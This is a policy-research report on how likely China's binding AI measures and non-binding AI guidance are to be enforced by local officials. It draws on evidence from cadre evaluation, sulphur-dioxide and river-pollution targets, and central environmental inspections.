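# Predicting whether Chinese AI safety rules will be enforced on the ground

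## China's AI rules and what it means to enforce them

Since 2022, China's central government has regulated artificial intelligence through separate rules rather than a single law. Each rule covers one kind of service, such as apps that recommend videos, tools that make deepfakes, chatbots, or AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the central internet regulator, wrote most of these rules and leads their enforcement. Standards, frameworks and policy papers supplement the rules, and the leading developers have also made their own safety promises.

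A published rule is good evidence of what Beijing wants. Whether it changes how a company in Hangzhou or Shenzhen behaves depends on the officials who inspect, report and punish, many of whom work for a city or county. It also depends on the text of the rule, because officials can punish a firm only for breaching a binding requirement.

### Which texts bind a firm

The highest-ranking rules are statutes passed by the national legislature, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. These general laws apply to any AI system that handles personal data or involves network security. The CAC and other ministries set most AI-specific duties one level down, in administrative measures. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes this as a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write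 a narrow rule for each new technology and leave the general laws in place. The table lists the main measures. Its details on the companion rules come from *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI.

| Binding measure | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that can sway public opinion; let users switch personalised recommendations off |
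| Deep synthesis (deepfakes and other synthetic media) | January 2023 | Verify users' real names; mark synthetic content |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; review content; handle complaints; register certain public services before launch |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Attach a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata; platforms must check for the hidden one |
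| AI ethics review | Spring 2026 | Set up an ethics committee; obtain outside expert review for certain high-risk projects |
| Human-like companion services | July 2026 | Disclose that the companion is an AI; guard against emotional dependency; offer no virtual partners to minors |

The registration that appears twice in the table goes by the name of filing, and for public chatbots it works as approval before release.

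The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude research and development that the public cannot use. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and run it internally without being subject to them. The ethics review measures apply earlier, requiring universities, institutes and companies to have a committee review projects before work proceeds. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which both promotes the AI industry and sets standards for it, issued them with nine other bodies. AI Safety in China points out that the draft required committees only "where conditions permit", and that the final text dropped this phrase. But supporting standards still had to provide much of the operational detail, including how to assess an ethical risk and who is competent to review it.

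A provision can also have the full force of a statute without imposing any obligations on firms. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new Article 20 on AI, under which the state will support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, and AI Safety in China concluded that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. Legal 500 expects it to serve as a legislative basis for later, more specific rules.

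Technical standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those with the prefix GB/T are only recommended. The labelling rules rely on a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, which specifies how to build the labels. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, a law firm's country guide, lists three recommended standards from 2025 that cover the security of generative AI services, their training data and the annotation of that data. Firms are formally free to ignore recommended standards, but regulators refer to them when judging compliance. Where a chatbot needs approval before launch, a recommended standard that reviewers use as their checklist can constrain its developer as tightly as a statute would. How much standards constrain firms depends on which ones officials consult when they decide whether to approve a product, so the number of standards is a poor measure of constraint. MIIT put that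 number at nearly 200 "key" AI standards in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which deals most directly with severe risks, is not binding, so no firm can violate it, although regulators and standard-writers have drawn on it. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, first published it in 2024, updated it in September 2025 and has since produced version 3.0.

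Voluntary promises carry even less legal weight, because a signatory who breaks one has broken no law. In December 2024 a group of leading Chinese developers signed safety commitments under an industry alliance, and newer pledges have followed. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, twenty organisations launched a self-discipline convention on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) lists Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant and Douyin among them. The twenty also include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, so the government had some involvement.

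### The opinions on AI agents

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, jointly issued a document on AI agents. The CAC introduced it to the press in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Some secondary accounts call the document enforceable from 15 July 2026, but they seem to have confused it with the companion rules, which took effect on that date.

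The official wording suggests that the document is not a binding rule. The translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, uses the term "implementation opinions" and gives the document's purpose as carrying out the State Council's "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The government's English summary, on gov.cn, uses the word "guidelines" and sorts the measures under four headings: technical foundations, applications, industry growth and safety. Half a year later, the state news agency's reporters still presented it mainly as a plan for adoption. *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2026) mentions its 19 application scenarios, then cites the State Council's target of over 90 per cent adoption of agents and smart devices by 2030.

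Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules of ministries or local governments may create penalties. Opinions are none of these, so officials cannot fine a firm merely for departing from them. An operator whose agent leaks personal data can still be penalized under the Personal Information Protection Law, as it could before May 2026. Opinions tell lower levels of government what to work on. Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026) describes ten measures on agents that four Beijing city government agencies issued in October 2026. These deal mostly with computing power, technology and applications, but their safety provisions include a plan to "explore" supervising agents by category and risk level.

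### Where a general AI law stands

In 2023, the State Council, China's cabinet, planned to submit a draft of a single law covering all of AI to the legislature. The project was on the legislature's agendas for 2024 and 2025, according to CMS, and in the 2026 plan, according to Legal 500, but there was still no official draft. Scholars have written their own drafts. One led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated AI regulator and require a licence for high-risk activities. A much shorter, 13-page draft from Nanjing University, published in April 2026, would set out principles and leave the detail to later rules. That same month, according to AI Safety in China, two articles in state media argued against a unified law on the ground that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

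Since then, officials have favoured legislation. The State Council's 2026 work plan called for faster progress on it, according to the policy digest *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the AI law, as reported in TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of an NDRC department, announced faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, on separate legislation for data, computing power and algorithms, and on safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of an AI system. The report gives no date for any of these. Annual plans have contained similar entries for three years, so it seems safer to assume that enforcement in 2027 will still rest on the measures in the table.

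A general AI law could still matter a good deal for enforcement because it could authorize larger fines. A 2021 State Council notice limits the fines a ministry can create by its own rule to 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars) in most cases. Larger fines require a statute or a State Council regulation. The force of the promised life-cycle standards will depend on whether they are issued as mandatory (GB) or recommended (GB/T).

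### Who enforces, and who pays them

Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments, more than 300 cities and prefectures below them, and some 2,800 counties and urban districts below those. Most ministries have a counterpart at each level. A local regulator therefore answers both to the ministry above it, which supplies the rules and technical instructions, and to the Party committee and government of its own province, city or county, which normally choose its leaders and pay its staff. Chinese officials call the vertical tie a "line" and the horizontal one a "block". When the two conflict, the block has more leverage because it controls salaries and appointments. Beijing runs a few services, such as customs, directly, but the CAC's local branches are under local control, and a city's internet office is an organ of the city's Party committee.

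According to Legal 500, local governments are responsible for supervising AI within their territory. These governments also want to attract AI companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how provinces and cities responded to the 2017 national AI plan with research parks and generous subsidies, competing to become national hubs.

Beijing's city government both enforces AI rules and promotes the AI industry. Its internet office handles filings (259 large models by October 2026) and applies the labelling and companion rules. According to Science and Technology Daily, the office also acted against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps in that year's campaign against AI abuses. The city's economic bureau offers up to 30 million yuan to eligible AI projects, and the district of Haidian subsidises computing power. AI firms in the city raised more than 95 billion yuan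 in the first half of 2026, over 30 per cent of the national total. The internet office's deputy head, Li Degang, said that the scale of use required government to offer its services early. The campaign suggests that Beijing's inspectors do act, and none of this proves that they go easy on local firms. But an official who wanted to shut down a large developer would be acting against their own government's declared policy. Whether officials put enforcement or growth first depends heavily on how their superiors score and promote them.

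Other bodies are also involved in enforcement. The market regulator deals with misleading claims and unfair competition, and the police deal with fraud and other crimes that use AI. Injured users can also sue. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports an opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it is also at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the higher the duty of care of its developer and provider relative to its users.

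### Five steps from a rule to a change in conduct

Five things have to happen for a rule, such as the ban on offering virtual partners to minors, to change what a firm does. The rule must cover the conduct, someone must inspect the firm, the inspection must detect the violation, a penalty must follow, and the firm must then change its behavior permanently.

Enforcement depends first on which services a rule covers, and that is partly a matter of drafting. The final companion rules apply only to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", a narrower scope than in the draft. They clearly cover a dedicated girlfriend app, but a general chatbot that a fifteen-year-old has talked into playing a girlfriend is a harder case. Vague wording can also defeat a rule at this stage. Singer and Sheehan observe that the 2022 and 2023 rules on algorithms and deepfakes pushed platforms to add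 a switch for turning recommendations off, but that many other provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The switch is concrete enough for an inspector to check. The companion rules also mix concrete and vague requirements. The concrete ones include the ban on virtual partners for minors and the duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact in a crisis, such as when a user talks of suicide. But the provider must also take "necessary intervention measures" in such a crisis, which is vaguer than the draft's requirement that a human take over the conversation.

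Next, someone at an internet office has to inspect the app, and there are many apps to inspect. The inspector then has to detect a violation, which for this ban means establishing that some users are minors. If the app relies on the age that users type in, an inspector who checks only the sign-up page will find nothing wrong. If the inspector does find a violation, the office may issue a rectification order, which tells the developer to fix the problem by a deadline and usually carries no fine. The office may also have the app removed from the stores or impose a fine where the law allows one. A year later, the ban has worked only if the developer has kept the age check through every update and has not relaunched the old product under a new name.

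Weak enforcement at several steps multiplies into a low overall risk of punishment. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials inspect half of all companion apps in a year, that an inspection finds half of the violations present, and that 40% of those lead to a fine. A firm that breaks the rule then has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or one-in-ten, chance of being fined that year. If the fine is 100,000 yuan, the expected cost is 10,000 yuan a year, far less than a working age check is likely to cost. Removal from the app stores is a much stronger deterrent, because a firm may take even a one-in-ten chance of losing its whole business seriously. Firms also comply before they are penalized, so a rule can succeed with few penalties on record.

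### How researchers can tell

That last possibility makes enforcement hard to study, and researchers have used several methods. Theoretical models use officials' incentives to predict which orders they will neglect, but can't show how often they do so. Statistical studies compare places that a policy reached with places it did not. Researchers also use data forensics to look for signs of manipulation in reported figures, such as pollution readings that cluster suspiciously just below a legal limit. In field experiments, they randomly choose which firms or governments receive, say, a public complaint. This gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but usually for only one narrow intervention. Case studies use documents and interviews to show how a single failure came about, but not how common such failures are. Another source is the enforcement record, which includes fines, removed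 apps and completed filings. Agencies publish these numbers about their own work, and the numbers include only the violations that somebody caught, so a rise in penalties may mean more offending or more inspecting.

Many of the statistical comparisons use a method called difference-in-differences. For example, inspectors from Beijing might visit one group of cities but not another. Average sulphur dioxide might then fall from 60 to 45 micrograms per cubic metre in the visited cities and from 50 to 44 in the others.

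| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited cities | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Other cities | 50 | 44 | −6 |

The method subtracts the change in the other cities from the change in the visited cities: −15 − (−6) = −9. The fall of 6 in the other cities represents whatever was happening everywhere, such as milder weather or a weaker economy, and the remaining fall of 9 is the estimated effect of the visit. Looking only at the visited cities would attribute the full drop of 15 to the inspectors, while comparing only the "after" figures would suggest they had almost no effect, because the two groups ended up nearly equal.

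The estimate assumes that without the visit, pollution in the visited cities would also have fallen by 6. Researchers usually test this assumption by checking whether pollution in the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years, but it can still fail. If the inspectors picked cities in an unusually bad year, some of the improvement would have come anyway. If factories moved production from the visited cities to the others, pollution in the others fell by less than it otherwise would have, and the estimate is too large. The method also needs places the policy didn't affect, and there are few of these for the AI rules because each rule took effect nationwide on a single day.

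## Why local officials carry out some central orders and neglect others

Beijing issues more instructions than a county government has staff to carry out, and it sees only part of what the county does. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the central government) has to rely on an agent (the local official) who has their own aims and knows far more about local conditions. A county's Party secretary may know which factories discharge pollutants at night, while a ministry in Beijing knows only what the county reports and what its own instruments detect. Beijing can't reward effort it can't see, so it rewards results it can measure and hopes they reflect that effort.

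That can work fairly well for a single task, but local officials have dozens, and a reward for one draws time away from the others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this multitasking problem in 1991. In their model, a stronger reward for a measurable task can leave the principal worse off if the agent takes the extra effort from a task that matters more but is harder to measure.

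### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a city scores its district leaders out of 100, with 60 points for growth and 40 for safety. Each leader decides what share of staff time goes to growth (g) and what share to safety (s), so that g + s = 1. Returns diminish, because the first safety inspections find the worst problems and later ones find less. A square root is a simple way to express this:

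score = 60√g + 40√s

The score is highest when the leader divides staff time in proportion to the squares of the weights, 3,600 to 1,600, which gives safety 31% of the time.

Now suppose the city sees only half of what the safety work achieves, because prevented accidents leave no trace. The safety term shrinks to 20√s, the ratio becomes 3,600 to 400, and safety gets 10% of staff time. Halving the visibility of safety work has cut the effort spent on it by two thirds, even though it is still worth 40 points on paper.

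The city then makes safety a veto target, which means that missing it cancels a leader's achievements on all the other targets. It requires a visible safety result of at least 0.3, on a scale where 1 is the most that a district could achieve. Since the city sees only half of the actual result, √s, that result has to reach 0.6, which takes 36% of staff time. The leader's score is now 60 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6 = 60. Carrying on as before would have earned 63 points, but the city would have cancelled them.

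| Scoring scheme | Staff time on safety | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|
| City sees all safety results | 31% | 72 |
| City sees half of them | 10% | 63 |
| City sees half, and safety is a veto target | 36% | 60 |

The veto more than triples the effort spent on safety, and the leader loses three points. But the leader has no reason to spend more than 36% of their time on safety, because any further time earns more points if spent on growth. The example also treats safety as one activity. If the city counts site visits but not what inspectors find, a sensible leader will order many short visits.

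### How superiors score officials

Superiors score Chinese officials through the target responsibility system. *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China* reports that they have evaluated officials every year since the 1980s against targets such as economic growth, applying some targets more strictly than others. Officials who repeatedly miss a hard target or a veto target can lose pay, promotion or, in the worst case, their office. The Party and government hierarchy imposes these penalties on individual officials without needing a court case or a public finding.

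The leader held responsible for a target usually heads a territory, and the regulator works under that leader. *Local Governance in China*, a study of environmental management, quotes a city environmental bureau employee's response to the idea that the bureau's chief should swim in the local river: "The one who should go swim is the party secretary". A bureau needs the secretary's support to close a large factory, and putting a target in the secretary's evaluation is one way to get it.

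Only a few targets can be veto targets, where failure cancels all of an official's other achievements. If there were ten, an official who couldn't meet them all would again have to choose among them. Stoerk (2018) writes in *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution control in China* that when Beijing made cuts in sulphur dioxide a veto target in 2006, only growth, social stability and the one-child policy had comparable priority.

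The pattern is older than the pollution targets. *Selective policy implementation in rural China* (O'Brien and Li, 1999) describes local officials who pressed villagers to pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, but ignored policies that forbade excessive levies and coercion, which were harder to measure. Both sets of policies came from above, so officials were not simply resisting the centre. O'Brien and Li trace the difference to how the Party manages its cadres, the officials whose careers it controls. Each level of government manages the leaders of the level immediately below through responsibility contracts. The end of mass campaigns, in which villagers could criticise officials, also removed a check on them. Some villagers responded with what O'Brien and Li call "rightful resistance", holding local officials to the centre's stated policies.

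In a later comment on another scholar's work, O'Brien went further and suggested that the system of rule may depend on officials ignoring many instructions without being punished. The centre announces more ambitious policies than officials can carry out, and those who study weak implementation may take its words too seriously. On this view, a neglected rule isn't always a failure of control, because Beijing may know about the neglect and tolerate it until the subject becomes urgent.

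How local officials treat AI safety depends largely on whether these evaluations include it and in what form. The State Council has already set a numerical target for AI adoption by 2030. The research on cadre evaluation described here covers growth and pollution, mostly before 2015, so it can't show how much weight safety and security carry in 2026, or whether any province or city scores its leaders on AI safety. If officials were only told to "attach importance" to AI safety, their superiors would have no way to measure compliance. A target for completed filings would probably lead officials to get more filings done. A limit on serious AI incidents would give them a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason not to record them.

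### Whether performance wins promotion

All this assumes that scores affect careers, which political scientists and economists have disputed for two decades. One side describes promotion as a tournament in which leaders of the same rank compete for a few higher posts, and their superior only has to rank them on a common measure. Economic growth works well as that measure because every province reports it and a national boom or slump affects all the contestants, leaving their ranking roughly intact. Leaders in this tournament would put all their effort into growth and neglect whatever doesn't count towards the ranking.

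*Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) examined the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 and found that those whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. The result held up under various checks, but it is a correlation. Powerful friends might help a leader get both a promising province and, later, a promotion.

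In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) reached a different conclusion about the Central Committee, the body of senior officials from which the Party's top leadership comes. According to Kostka and Yu's (2015) summary, the study found that factional ties to top leaders, education and the revenue that a leader's province collected explained advancement. Kostka and Yu also cite 2008 research on city leaders by the political scientist Pierre Landry, who found that the system neither rewarded good economic performance nor penalised laggards. Patronage isn't the only factor in Shih, Adolph and Liu's account, since collecting revenue is an easily measured kind of performance.

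The two studies conflict less directly than they seem to. Li and Zhou looked at whether provincial leaders were promoted or left office before 1996, while Shih and colleagues looked at who rose within the Party's elite. Connections may matter most near the top, where all the candidates have respectable records. Kefan Chen has since collected almost two decades of annual growth targets from more than 300 cities to study how officials' promotion prospects relate to meeting the target, rather than to growth alone.

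The promotion tournament can affect enforcement without fully explaining who gets promoted. A veto target works as long as officials believe that missing it could end their careers, even if a patron later chooses whom to promote from among those who met it. A better test is therefore whether officials with more to gain from a good score behave differently from those with less to gain. The two river studies described below make that comparison using officials' ages.

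### Ministries with different aims

Local officials also answer to more than one authority. Political scientists use the term "fragmented authoritarianism" for a system in which ministries of equal rank can't give each other orders, so they have to bargain over any rule that affects several of them. Economic ministries gain money and prestige when growth is the priority, while regulators gain from control. When ministries disagree, they often settle on vague wording, which leaves the local offices that apply the rule to choose between the two.

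The 2026 opinions on AI agents look like a product of this process, since the CAC issued them jointly with two bodies that promote industry. The opinions list many applications and impose few firm duties, which might well be the result of a bargain among the three. But a single cautious regulator facing a new technology might have written the same thing, and we can't tell which happened from the text alone.

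An agency's rank affects how much it can win in such bargaining. According to Stoerk, the environmental regulator was still weak in 2005 and had no reliable data of its own on sulphur dioxide. It became a full ministry in March 2008 and could then track the pollutant independently of the provinces.

Enforcing one central body's rules can also weaken enforcement of another's. *Land Use Supervision and Environmental Pollution* examines the central bureaus that Beijing set up to stop illegal land use. The bureaus reduced violations, but local officials then relaxed environmental enforcement, and pollution in their cities rose. The paper's explanation is that officials had less industrial land to offer investors, so they offered laxer pollution rules instead to meet their growth targets. The effect was strongest in cities whose leaders had the strongest promotion incentives.

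### The sulphur dioxide targets

Two successive five-year plans come close to a natural test of whether a target needs consequences for failure to be effective. The plan for 2001–2005 called for a 10% cut in sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and causes acid rain. The target had little political backing, and emissions didn't fall. The plan for 2006–2010 also called for a 10% cut, but Beijing divided it among the provinces, had their governments sign binding contracts and made it a veto target. Emissions in 2010 were 14.3% lower than in 2005 (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rural-Urban Inequality in Pollution Control in China*). The comparison suggests that consequences helped, but the regulator was also promoted to a ministry in the same period, and emission statistics from 2005 were poor.

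Stoerk dealt with the second problem by using data from a NASA satellite that had begun measuring the gas just before the policy started. The provinces' targets ranged from no reduction to more than 25%, so Stoerk could test whether stricter targets led to larger cuts, using a difference-in-differences comparison. Pollution fell by 11% for each standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between provinces) by which a target was stricter. Provincial governments with targets stricter by the same amount also made 30% more political statements about air pollution. Provinces at first complied only in what they said, and later cut pollution, mainly by closing small, inefficient power plants.

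Stoerk also collected prefecture-level data covering a third of the country and combined them with figures on the number of enforcement officials. The targets had no larger effect where there were more officials. This fits how the cuts were made, since a governor can close a power plant with one decision and everyone can see whether it is still running. Rules that require repeated checks on thousands of small firms, or on software that changes every week, probably depend much more on the number of inspectors.

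*Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats* (Chen, Li and Lu, 2018) examines what local officials gave up to meet a central target. In late 2005, Beijing made sulphur dioxide the main criterion for evaluating city mayors and Party secretaries. The difference-in-differences study focuses on cities in the "Two Control Zones", which Beijing had designated in 1998 to fight acid rain and where the reduction goal was stricter. The zones covered about 11% of China's land and produced about 60% of its sulphur dioxide, according to *Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control*. The 1998 policy had failed to reduce emissions, but after the new criterion was introduced, both emissions and economic growth fell significantly. The fall in growth is the more telling result because it means that leaders accepted a loss on the goal that the tournament account puts first, though it doesn't show that they would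 do the same for a goal without a numerical target.

Other studies suggest the cuts were uneven. *Regulation, Emissions and Productivity* (Callaway, Li and colleagues, 2024) found only modest changes in manufacturers' average and total emissions under the same plan. This need not contradict Stoerk's result, which concerned power plants rather than manufacturers. *New Evidence on the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maurel and Pernet) found that private firms drove the reductions in the control zones, while sectors dominated by state-owned companies responded less. Local leaders may find it hard to discipline companies with their own connections in Beijing.

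Chen, Han and colleagues found a further gap between urban and rural areas. They compared urban and rural counties within the same prefecture, before and after 2006, and across prefectures with stricter and looser targets. For every 1% reduction required of a prefecture, emissions in rural counties fell by 0.71% less than in urban ones. Rural residents also became more likely than urban ones to report a recent illness. The bias against rural areas appeared only when prefectures decided where to make the cuts, a choice that the targets left open. The researchers found no such bias in the targets that Beijing set for provinces, or in those that provinces set for prefectures. Differences in pollution levels, abatement costs and the difficulty of monitoring didn't explain the bias.

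The worked example also predicted that officials would stop once they had met a minimum. Cao, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives*, tested this with daily air quality readings from cities that had a minimum standard for air and strong rewards for growth. Once a city was certain to meet its air target for the period, its air got significantly worse. But air tended to improve in cities that were already certain to miss their target, though less so in cities under greater pressure to grow. The example would not predict this improvement, because a leader whose score is already zero has nothing more to lose by neglecting the air. Perhaps superiors treat a narrow miss more leniently than a bad one.

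### Rivers at provincial borders

When a province pollutes a river near its downstream border, it gets the jobs and tax revenue while its neighbour gets the dirty water. *Polluting thy neighbor* (Cai, Chen and Gong, 2016) documented this pattern in China, and an earlier version of the research estimated that water-polluting production was about 30% higher in a province's most downstream county than elsewhere. *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2015) tested whether career incentives could reduce this pollution. From 2006, evaluations of local leaders included chemical oxygen demand (COD), the amount of oxygen needed to break down the organic matter in a water sample. The evaluations counted readings at provincial borders, and a downstream province could complain to Beijing about its upstream neighbour.

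The study uses readings from 499 monitoring stations up to 2010, about 100 of them at provincial borders. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the published results, *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015), chemical oxygen demand (COD) at the border stations averaged 12.6 milligrams per litre before the reform, about 70% more than in the interior. After the reform, COD fell by about 2 milligrams per litre more at the borders than elsewhere. Petroleum, mercury and phenol, which are more harmful to health but were not in the evaluation criteria, showed no comparable improvement at the borders.

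*Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, a 2013 working paper, gives an explanation that resembles the veto example with some uncertainty added. It models a leader who can't tell how much the neighbouring province will discharge but may be blamed for a bad reading near the border. As a precaution, such a leader cuts pollution near the border to a little below the target, and does just enough to meet the target in the interior.

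The 2-milligram gap, however, may not reflect special effort at the borders. In the working paper's data, average COD across all stations fell by 45% between 2004 and 2010. If COD had fallen by 45% everywhere, border readings would have dropped by about 5.7 milligrams and interior readings by about 3.3, because the borders started out dirtier. That would be enough to produce a gap of more than 2 milligrams.

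The other tests support the career explanation more strongly. COD at the borders fell much more where provincial leaders were young enough to expect another promotion. New pulp and paper mills also opened farther from border stations after 2006, but not farther from interior stations. That industry accounted for about 2.5% of industrial output but almost a third of industrial COD, so it was the obvious industry for a leader to move.

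Leaders did not abandon the unmeasured pollutants altogether, either. The average petroleum reading in the working paper's data fell by about two thirds over the same years, presumably in part because a modern treatment plant removes several pollutants at once. We can't tell from the study whether people downstream were better off overall. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* (Chen, Kahn and colleagues, 2016) found that unevenly strict rules along the Yangtze pushed polluting industry upstream, where its discharges did more damage to everyone downstream.

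### Upstream and downstream of a monitoring station

*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that officials focus on measured pollution rather than pollution itself. A water monitoring station detects only the pollution that flows past it. A factory one kilometre upstream can therefore worsen the reading on which a leader's promotion partly depends, while an identical factory just downstream cannot. Officials who cared about the river itself would have no reason to treat the two factories differently.

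He and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a line where the treatment changes abruptly. The comparison is fair if the cases are otherwise alike. Firms on the two sides looked similar before 2003, and the government had chosen the stations' sites in the 1990s for hydrological reasons, before the readings affected anyone's career. The sample covers 161 stations, with production data on 17,726 firms and emissions data on a separate set of 9,797.

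Polluting firms just upstream of a station emitted over 57% less COD than those just downstream. The upstream firms' productivity (output for a given quantity of labour, capital and materials) was over 24% lower, mainly because they had spent heavily on treatment equipment and cleaner processes. Firms in non-polluting industries showed no gap. Among polluters, the gap extended only about five kilometres upstream, because the river dilutes discharges from farther away before they reach the station. In 2004, upstream firms paid more in discharge fees than downstream firms, although they discharged less.

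The timing of the productivity gap and the ages of local leaders both suggest that career incentives caused it. The gap appeared only after 2003, when Beijing began to link water readings to promotion. Under an unwritten rule, city-level leaders cannot be promoted once they reach 57. The gap was large under Party secretaries younger than 56 but small and statistically insignificant under older ones. This is better evidence for the incentive explanation than a correlation between growth and promotion, because it shows that officials change what they enforce as their prospects change.

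The measured targets still did some good. Between 2002 and 2007, average water quality at the stations improved by more than half a grade on a six-grade scale. The readings exaggerate the improvement, since officials concentrated on the stretches whose pollution the stations could detect. But industrial COD emissions across the country also fell by 27.6% between 2000 and 2007. The study doesn't establish how much of that fall came from the career incentives.

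Enforcement also varied by type of firm. He et al. found no significant productivity loss among state-owned companies or firms with fewer than 50 employees, though the sample included few state-owned companies. Large private firms bore most of the burden. They pollute enough to affect pollution readings and have less bargaining power than state-owned companies.

At some stations technicians tested the water, while others tested it automatically and sent the results straight to Beijing. The upstream-downstream gap existed at both kinds but was significantly larger at the automatic ones. From this, He and colleagues conclude that local officials had been manipulating readings at the manual stations, which was cheaper than making a factory clean up.

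## What happens to pollution during and after central inspections

A target leaves the local leader in charge of enforcement, and a leader can meet it while still protecting a favoured factory or tolerating doctored readings. Since late 2015, Beijing has also sent its own teams to check on factories and the officials responsible for them. These central environmental inspections are an example of campaign enforcement, in which the central government orders a short, intense drive against one kind of violation, outside routine inspection. Chinese authorities have also used campaigns against corruption, poor sanitation and, in 2026, abuses of AI.

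### From the first signal to the team's departure

A campaign begins when top leaders signal that a subject has become urgent. After weeks of hazardous smog in Beijing in 2013, Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war against pollution" in 2014, and in July 2015 a central reform commission proposed the inspections. In the first round, according to *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019), the environment ministry and the Party's General Office supplied most members of each team, and a province learned the details of its visit at most six weeks ahead. Most of the officials and plant operators Karplus and Wu asked in two provinces had heard only a few days before.

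Each inspection team stayed in a province for about a month. It visited firms unannounced and opened hotlines, mailboxes and social media accounts for complaints, which it passed to the city's environmental bureau to investigate. If the bureau confirmed a complaint, the firm could face a fine, a rectification order, legal action or closure, and officials could face discipline. Shine's *Inspections test the mettle of local officials* describes a resident's 2017 tip to inspectors about an illegal burial of dead pigs. The inspectors sent the tip to the government of Huzhou, a city in eastern China, on 30 August, and diggers arrived the next day. Within ten days the authorities had detained six people and found over 300 tons of carcasses, and the Party's discipline office was investigating local officials.

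After leaving, the team sent its findings to the province. City governments then had 30 days to send the State Council a plan for fixing each problem, and provincial leaders had to publish the plan and report on progress.

The first round started with a pilot in Hebei, the province around Beijing, and reached all 31 provinces by the end of 2017. Inspectors investigated over 135,000 complaints and punished over 29,000 companies. Almost 18,000 officials were held to account, and 1,527 people were detained. Fines totaled 1.4 billion yuan, an average of less than 50,000 yuan per punished company. That is a trivial sum for a large factory, so the threat of closure and the risk to officials' careers were probably stronger deterrents.

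The inspections have since become regular. By August 2026, according to Xinhua, teams had covered every province three times, assigned 6,475 rectification tasks and handled 380,000 complaints. During one month-long batch in May and June, Xinhua reported, the teams received 34,896 complaints. After removing invalid and duplicate ones, they forwarded 20,154 to local authorities, which had fully or partly closed 12,059 by the time the teams left. A new environmental code, in force since August, includes provisions on the inspections, according to Xinhua's *China deploys five teams for latest batch of environmental inspections* (2026). Firms can now expect the inspectors to come back, whereas nobody knew whether they would during the first round, which most of the research covers.

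### Why Beijing resorts to campaigns

The usual explanation is that local agencies lack the staff and money to watch every firm all year, so violations accumulate until the government concentrates its resources in one big push, hoping to frighten firms into compliance.

Denise van der Kamp, in *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023), offers a different explanation for the harshest measures, in which officials suddenly close or demolish factories, whether or not those factories comply with the law. She calls this "blunt force regulation" and argues that it helps Beijing control its own bureaucrats. Beijing would have to check many factories repeatedly to find out whether a county enforces an emission standard properly, but only once to find out whether the county obeyed an order to shut them all.

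Van der Kamp points out that closures continued even though China's environmental agencies gained staff steadily between 2005 and 2016 and automatic monitors now measure emissions at all major industrial sources. But her own data also show more closure orders from above in places with fewer enforcement resources, which fits the explanation that closures make up for weak capacity. In an interview with Goron (2023), *Clean Air at What Cost?*, she said that poor places are the least able to recover from closures, so their officials would be unlikely to choose this method just to save on inspectors. The orders she studied came from ministries, as lists of firms to close or downsize by a deadline. They show that Beijing wanted the closures, but it may have chosen them for poor cities because those cities couldn't manage subtler enforcement.

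A case from Linyi, a city in Shandong province, fits her account better. In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned the mayor after inspectors found major violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies. Five days later, city leaders ordered 57 large factories to stop production, including some that regulators had already verified as compliant. The city evidently knew these plants were compliant and closed them anyway, so a shortage of inspectors can't be the whole explanation.

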